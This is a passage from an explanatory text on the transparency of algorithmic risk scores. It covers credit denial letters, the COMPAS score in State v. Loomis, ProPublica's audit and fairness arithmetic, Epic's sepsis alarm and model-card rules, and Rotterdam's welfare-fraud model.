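Lenders can reply that they are not required to give a full account of the model. Nair and colleagues write that the rules "are not prescriptive", except that explanations must be clear and well supported, and the official interpretation largely supports this reading. It discourages long lists and does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted. Fuller disclosure also has practical problems. The most helpful baseline for an applicant may be the nearest point at which she would have passed, because it gives the smallest change she needs to make. But that point differs between applicants, which Nair and colleagues think would be hard to explain to customers, and it can only be estimated from past data. Including exact points in every letter would also reveal the formula and help people game it.

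The reply makes a convincing case for short letters, since few applicants would be better off with a table of Shapley values for 200 features. Its case is weaker on how lenders select the reasons. The shorter the letter, the more it matters which factors the lender drops, and those depend on the baseline with which it compares the applicant. "Lawful" is also a higher standard than it sounds, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. Whether missed payments were a principal reason for the woman with 585 points depends on a comparison that her letter need not disclose. In one more line, the lender could tell her whether it had compared her with the average applicant, with people who had just passed or with a perfect score. She would then know what "principal" meant in her case, and the lender would not have to reveal any of the weights.

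## The COMPAS risk score in a Wisconsin court

Eric Loomis went to prison in Wisconsin after a judge consulted a computer-generated score that rated him a high risk. Nobody had to tell him how the software arrived at the score, whereas an American lender that turns down a credit card applicant has to give her its principal reasons. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, although one complained that the court did not understand the score.

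### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its vendor, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. The software uses the offender's criminal file and an interview. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, put the number of questions at 137. They include whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*.

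One part of the resulting report covers needs, such as housing or treatment for addiction. The other shows the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime as three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An 8 means that the person resembles a group of past offenders who reoffended relatively often, not that the person has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

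Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Just before *Machine Bias* appeared, the company told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but did not share the calculations. Outsiders were unsure even how many inputs the risk score used. Two years later, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that it has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 questions are for the needs assessment. In Loomis's appeal, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it scored everyone alike and then compared men with other men.

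### What Loomis and the judge could see

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other three charges into account.

The report for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that showed high risk on all three scales. It also included a reminder that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two sentences added up to six years in prison and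 five years under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways: he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and the score took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

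On the first point, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which judges had sentenced people on the basis of reports the defendants could not read. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found those cases not fully comparable, because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

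This reasoning addresses the real danger that a judge holds information the defendant never sees, but it does less to ensure that the score is accurate. A defendant with the list could spot a clerk's error, like the missed payment entered twice in the loan example, but he could not tell whether correcting it would change his score, or whether the software had added up correct answers wrongly.

The court rejected the other two arguments as well. It held that a judge could consider group data if it was weighed with other evidence, and that taking account of sex made the predictions more accurate. The justices also gave weight to the judge's statement at a later hearing that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". This is a counterfactual explanation of a human decision, and nobody can test it because the judge had already seen the bar chart. An engineer could test a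 similar claim about a lender's network by changing one input and running it again.

### The warnings

The justices attached conditions. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of the following:

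- The vendor has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates disproportionately many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The comparison is with a national sample, nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant re-checking.
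- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

These warnings hardly amount to functional transparency, because they contain no figures. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often or for whom. Yet the justices themselves cited figures from a 2010 California study, in which the scale for general reoffending reached 0.70 on a common measure of accuracy and the scale for violence scored below that. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A judge could use that information to give the violence bar less weight than the others, but the required warnings apply equally to all three bars.

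Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that her colleagues had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works, but "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's accuracy, but the court turned it down over her objection. A trial judge with a page of warnings was unlikely to learn more than the state's highest court had, and the judge who sentenced Loomis had not known of these warnings.

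### ProPublica's audit

Seven weeks before the ruling, journalists had published the kind of figures the warnings lacked. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit that needed no access to the model. The journalists chose Broward County in Florida, which used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. After a records request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, including 11,757 assessed before trial.

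The journalists matched names and dates of birth with about 80,000 public court records to find out who had been arrested again. When they checked 400 matches by hand, just under 4 per cent were wrong. They counted anyone booked into jail for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. They had enough follow-up on 7,214 people to compare the outcome with the score, and they treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

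| Defendants | Arrested again | Wrongly rated medium or high, as a share of those not arrested again | Wrongly rated low, as a share of those arrested again | Arrested again, as a share of those rated medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (3,696) | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White (2,454) | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All (7,214) | 45% | 32% | 37% | 61% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rate fell in both groups, but it was about three times as high for Black defendants (16 per cent) as for white defendants (5 per cent).

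In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant said it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its argument on the last column of the table. A medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. Statisticians call this share the score's predictive value.

### Why both sides had their sums right

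Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. PPV is the predictive value. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. They are tied together by one equation:

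FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates of reoffending, their false-positive rates have to differ. Among N people, of whom a share p reoffend, the tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N non-reoffenders gives the false-positive rate, which therefore depends on p.

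Suppose that two groups have 100 members each, and that 50 people in group A and 40 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others in group A, and 24 reoffenders and 16 others in group B. Its false-alarm rate is 40 per cent in group A, where 50 people will not reoffend, and 27 per cent in group B, where 60 will not. To raise group B's rate to 40 per cent, the tool would have to flag eight more people there who will not reoffend. Only half of its flags in group B would then be correct, compared with 60 per cent in group A. The share of reoffenders flagged, the share of flags that are correct and the false-alarm rate can all be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never raises a false alarm.

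This settled the arithmetic of the dispute but not which measure should count. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, and so has reason to care about predictive value. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Chouldechova adds that when high scores bring harsher penalties, unequal error rates can put one group at a disadvantage even if the score meets the vendor's standard. She writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one".

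The base rates also need careful interpretation, because they measure arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders relative to everyone else in its two-year samples, which inflated the base rates and the predictive values. The mistake left the false-positive and false-negative rates largely unaffected, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) extended the outside audits to Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

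### Strangers and a two-feature model

The Broward records also let outsiders test whether the secret formula was any better than a simpler method. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with seven facts about each. The participants guessed who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), by Lin and colleagues, reports that they were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid pooled the guesses for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

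They then fitted simple statistical models to the same data. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports that a model using the seven facts was right 66.6 per cent of the time, and that one using only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS in both accuracy and bias. A defendant could calculate a two-feature score himself, which is a large part of the case for interpretable models.

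equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested the two-feature model on the same sample, which flatters a model, and that matching several other methods was evidence that COMPAS worked. The comparison with people has held up less well than the one with simple models. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, explains part of the difference. Dressel and Farid's participants saw only a few facts, all of them good predictors, and learned after each guess whether they had been right. Judges face a mass of detail and rarely find out how their predictions turned out. Researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, Scientific American reported.

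None of this justifies keeping a formula secret, because even one that predicts better than a judge may predict no better than a formula that anyone can read.

### Guessing at the formula

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, reports an attempt to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public data. Four made-up applications were enough to recover the invented lender's weights, but Rudin's group could not submit made-up defendants and had to work with whichever defendants were in the records.

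Rudin and colleagues concluded that the score does not fall by a fixed amount for each year of age, contrary to what the vendor had said. They argue that ProPublica made a faulty assumption about age in one of its analyses. Besides counting errors, the journalists had fitted a statistical model to the scores, which indicated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, even after adjustment for age, sex, previous crimes and later reoffending. If one group is younger than the other and the model handles age badly, some of the effect of age will appear as an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

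Their criticism does not affect the error table, which counts what happened to people with given scores and would look the same whatever the formula was. The 45 per cent figure was an inference about the inside of the model, and such inferences are fragile when outsiders can neither read the model nor test it. Rudin's reconstruction has the same weakness, which is why its conclusion goes no further than "not necessarily". The group also found signs that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and a secret formula makes such errors hard to catch.

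### What Loomis still lacked, and what has changed

If Loomis had had all of this research at his sentencing, he could have told the judge that about four in ten people with a medium or high score in one Florida county were not arrested again, and that two facts from his file would have predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. Those are good arguments for giving any COMPAS score less weight. But he would not have learned which of his 21 answers had put him in the top band, or whether he would still have been there with six arrests instead of 12.

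The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. The same year, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled that a defendant who had been given only a summary of his assessment from a different risk tool was entitled to see all of it, which is roughly the access Loomis already had. Idaho went further in 2019 with a law that opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops their makers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's requests. Under European law, a court or regulator weighs trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

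Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose using functional disclosure to decide when the law should require further disclosure. Developers can publish error rates by group without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the developer could try to rebut. ProPublica's table would presumably have triggered this presumption. The figures for almost any imperfect tool that has equal predictive value in groups with clearly different base rates would trigger it too. The presumption therefore makes more sense as a reason to examine how a tool works than as evidence of wrongdoing, and Cofone and Strandburg intend it that way.

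Slobogin criticizes the Loomis court for letting judges use COMPAS even though the court itself noted that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin. He also criticizes it for accepting a secrecy claim that made it harder to find out whom the tool had been tested on. He would have an independent body decide once, for a whole state, whether a tool is valid, because individual judges and underfunded defence lawyers are badly placed to do so. The judge in each case would check only whether the defendant has the risk factors in the report and whether the evaluator scored the tool properly. Loomis could have checked the risk factors using his list of 21 answers, but checking the scoring requires the scoring rules.

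## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Loomis wanted to check a single score about himself, but hospital staff receive risk scores for every patient on a ward and must decide many times a day whether a high one deserves their attention. They need functional transparency, above all about how often the score is right. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alarm with little evidence of its performance beyond the vendor's own figures. In 2021, researchers at one hospital reported that it performed far worse than those figures suggested.

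### What the alarm predicts

Sepsis is an extreme inflammatory response to a severe infection, and it stops organs from working properly. Hospitals try to find cases early because prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, using information already in the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. The first version is a logistic regression, so it is closer to the invented lender's formula than to a neural network.

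Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. A lower threshold detects more patients with sepsis but also interrupts staff about more patients who don't have it. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8 for the first version, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

Epic told its customers that the model had an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of septic patients who score above it against the share of other patients who do. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. COMPAS reached 0.70 in the California study.

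The area covers all thresholds, so it does not show how the alarm will perform at the one a hospital picks. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and predictive value at the threshold in use. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the alarm sounds, and predictive value here is the share of alarms that are correct.

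### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They counted patients as septic if they met the federal surveillance criteria, which combine blood cultures, several days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. They also counted patients who had a billing diagnosis of sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. About 7 per cent of stays met the definition.

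The area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the results for every 1,000 stays were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alarm's sensitivity was 33 per cent (22 of 66) and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent (22 of 181). It was right for 797 stays in 1,000, whereas an alarm that never went off would have been right for 934.

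The 22 correct alarms overstate the benefit, because doctors gave antibiotics promptly in about 17 of those cases anyway. The alarm identified only about five patients per 1,000 stays whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 patients who set it off.

### Epic's reply and later tests

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, objecting that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before relying on the alarm. If tuning means choosing a better threshold, its omission cannot account for the low area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Hospitals therefore had a good deal of technical transparency that the public lacked, but they could not learn from the formula how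 the alarm would perform on their own patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the disagreement to different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis, not to a miscalculation by Epic. He called Epic's definition, which used billing codes alone, imprecise. The Michigan researchers had counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they also counted scores from the three hours after it, the area under the curve rose from 0.63 to 0.80, well within Epic's range. As with COMPAS, both sides could have calculated correctly, but a warning that arrives after the illness has begun is much less useful to a doctor.

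Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the poor results of the sepsis model's first version. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alarm goes off. In a test on old records this looks like a successful prediction, but on the ward the doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.62 for all scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

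Elsewhere, published areas under the curve for the first version range widely, from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported poor results from two county emergency departments in Houston in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, published in 2022. Emergency patients whose alarms went to both their clinicians and a pharmacist got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours with usual care. An alarm with mediocre accuracy may still help if someone is assigned to respond to it.

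### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as its source for these figures.

That study followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would flag 60 per cent of septic patients. The counts below, worked out from their rates, are for every 1,000 encounters in the analysis:

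| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold | Sepsis, alarm | Sepsis, no alarm | False alarms | Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | 164 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | 109 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

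The new version performed better than the old one at every site and on every measure. At the same sensitivity, between 7 and 14 per cent of the old version's alarms were correct. The researchers found no sign that the new version performed disproportionately badly for patients of any particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

The table also shows that a hospital learns little from any single figure. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct than in Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more septic patients than the 16 shown.

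The table omits some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded anyone who became septic in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of septic patients, so a threshold that flags 60 per cent of the rest flags only about 42 per cent of all the hospital's septic patients.

The table counts each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can set off the alarm repeatedly. If each score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more reliable.

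The figures may also overstate the model's performance. The study's definition of sepsis required an order for cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may itself prompt a doctor to place that order. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, and they did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

### Model cards and datasheets

Computer scientists had proposed standard formats for this kind of information before the Michigan study. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish a document of a page or two with every trained model. It has nine sections:

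- Model details, such as the developer, date, version and type.
- Intended use, including uses that the developer advises against.
- Factors that might affect performance, such as patient groups, equipment or setting.
- Metrics, including any thresholds and the reason for choosing them.
- Evaluation data.
- Training data.
- Quantitative analyses, with results for each group as well as overall.
- Ethical considerations.
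- Caveats and recommendations.

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a companion format for documenting the data rather than the model. The people who assemble a dataset answer questions about why they created it, who funded it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

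Both formats consist mostly of functional disclosure, with some technical details about the model's type and training. For the first Epic model, the entries on evaluation data and labelling would have been the most useful. A hospital that learned from them that Epic had used billing codes to label sepsis cases would have had reason to doubt that an area under the curve of 0.83 meant the model could give early warning. A card's usefulness also depends on which tests its author chose to run, and the author is usually the vendor.

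### The source-attribute rule and its repeal

American regulators made a version of the model card compulsory for some medical software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, applied to predictive tools, such as a sepsis alarm, that a developer supplied as part of certified software.

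From January 2025, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation by the developer, performance, and monitoring plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes went to what Healthcare Dive called "a limited set of identified users" at the customer, so patients and outside researchers had no right to see them.

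The rule required developers to report performance on data from the same source as the training data. For tests on outside data and evidence about patients' health, they could state that the information was not available. An alarm like Epic's could therefore have complied with good figures from its vendor and no independent test.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Covington (2026). The final rule of October 26, 2026 removed only 14 criteria, but it still repealed the source attributes and the risk-management duty, both of which end on December 28, 2026.

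ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. The government expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, was broadly pleased with the result.

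A large majority of commenters on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, approve it and check its safety, few of whom work at the bedside. An analysis on Mondaq described the requirements as among the only federal transparency guardrails for AI in health care. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule would do little about an alarm that missed two-thirds of septic patients in every group.

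The opponents have the stronger argument about readers. A nurse responding to an alarm has no time to read 31 fields, and low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether a purchasing committee found them valuable. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts or test a tool themselves. But *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that only 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. Hospitals that haven't done so depend most on what the vendor discloses.

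### Whether proven performance is enough

All of this assumes that hospitals mainly need performance figures, a view the philosopher Alex John London defends in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. They use both because the drugs have been shown to work. Other treatments had a persuasive theory behind them but failed when tested. London concludes that a hospital should not give up accuracy for an explanation, provided that researchers have rigorously tested the system for the task and patients in question.

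The first Epic model supports his view in one respect. Customers could inspect its fairly simple formula, and hundreds of hospitals still used it. Its weakness became clear when researchers counted the septic patients it had missed.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when results from one hospital are applied to another. An aspirin tablet is the same in Ann Arbor and Atlanta, even if patients respond to it differently, but a sepsis score depends on local routines, such as how soon the laboratory returns a blood count and how readily doctors order antibiotics. So by London's own standard, a good result at Emory is not enough for Michigan. Wong and colleagues accordingly advise every hospital to test the revised model on its own patients.

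A local test can show that an alarm is failing without showing why. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic alarm in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff could tell from the alerts that something was wrong. To decide whether a higher threshold would fix it, they also had to know that the model treated fever as a sign of sepsis, when many of their patients now had a fever from a virus. Similarly, an engineer would need a list of the model's inputs to suspect the one for antibiotics, because an area under the curve of 0.63 does not indicate which input is at fault.

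So the reply to London is right about repair, but most people who use the alarm do not repair it. A nurse needs to know that about one alarm in eight on her ward is correct, and perhaps what set off this one. The hospital's data team and Epic's engineers need to know the inputs and how the model uses them. This is harder to provide for the second version, because hundreds of trees are not as easy to read as a weighted sum. The 2026 study could offer only probable reasons for the differences between its four sites.

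Performance figures also have to reach someone with the authority to act on them. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared, Epic reported that 95 health-care organisations were using the second version for live predictions and more than 100 were still using the first.

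## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Epic let its hospital customers read the sepsis formula but kept it from the public. In 2022, the Dutch city of Rotterdam agreed to give journalists the model it had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, which let them calculate a score for any hypothetical person. Amsterdam later gave some of the same journalists access to a simpler model, Smart Check, while the city was still developing it. Outsiders learned a great deal about both models, but very little of that information reached the residents the models had scored.

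### The Dutch background

In 2019, the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. It is still unclear how much the algorithm contributed. When parents tried to challenge the algorithm, officials told them they could not see its inputs.

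Another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from many government bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

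The trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) reminded Rotterdam's council that it had debated the use of SyRI in two of the city's neighbourhoods. They urged the council to stop profiling residents with algorithms until it was clear whether and how this could be lawful. By then, the city had been scoring welfare recipients for about four years.

### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

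Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare, who must report any change in their finances or living situation. From 2017, a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture ranked them by the risk that they had broken the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to show bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

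The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED investigated welfare-fraud models through more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras et al.) describes nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city first released the source code, the list of features with their relative importance, and its own performance reports, and it released the model file last.

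Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each feature instead. But the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the records. They kept the data for their analysis, arguing that this was in the public interest, and planned to delete it after publication.

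The data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). It had 315 features, including age, sex, languages, relationships and neighbourhood, as well as caseworkers' opinions, some of them about appearance. Like the second Epic version, the model consisted of many small decision trees. It had 500, each with up to nine tests, such as whether the person was female, and combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody could learn much by reading up to 4,500 tests, so the journalists ran the model instead.

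### What they ran on it

They first scored the real people in the data and compared groups, counting the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city did. Nearly 17 per cent of parents were high-risk. Then they made copies of the data, changing only one feature for everyone in each copy. When everyone had one child, only about 11 per cent of people were high-risk, so most of the parents' disadvantage came from things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

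The opposite happened with sex. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but almost 0.02 higher when nothing else differed, so other differences between the sexes offset part of the penalty. Age was by far the most important feature. Younger people scored higher, and changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

About 20 features concerned language. People were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

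The same method can explain a single score, as it could for the invented lender's network. A woman the model had flagged could have used it to find out what her score would have been if she had passed her Dutch exam. As in that network, the effect of a feature depends on the others. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without children.

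The journalists also changed several features together. When they changed everyone's record to that of a migrant mother, the model classified more than 26 per cent as high-risk, over five times as many as when they changed everyone's record to that of a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting profiles were improbable, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

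With the model and the records, outsiders could calculate how often it would flag people in any group and produce counterfactuals for any individual. They could not calculate error rates, because Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations. So Braun and colleagues could not say whether young people broke the rules more often or the model flagged them unfairly. ProPublica had the opposite problem with COMPAS, since it had the outcomes but not the model.

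The only accuracy figures came from the city, which evaluated the model and found it 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21 per cent of recipients. If the 50 per cent refers to that rate, about 32 per cent of the people the model picked had irregularities. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, reviewed the performance curve for the journalists and called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsher than the city's figure supports.

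Access to the code and data also exposed faults that no performance figure would have shown. The code included a test for whether the model flagged too many people of a particular age, sex, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. Age was the model's most important feature, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

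van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that anyone could have identified the biases before the city used the model by examining its categories. That is plausible for language, since a list with 20 language features is a warning in itself. But the list would not have shown that parenthood mattered little on its own, or that other features were masking part of the penalty for women.

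### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

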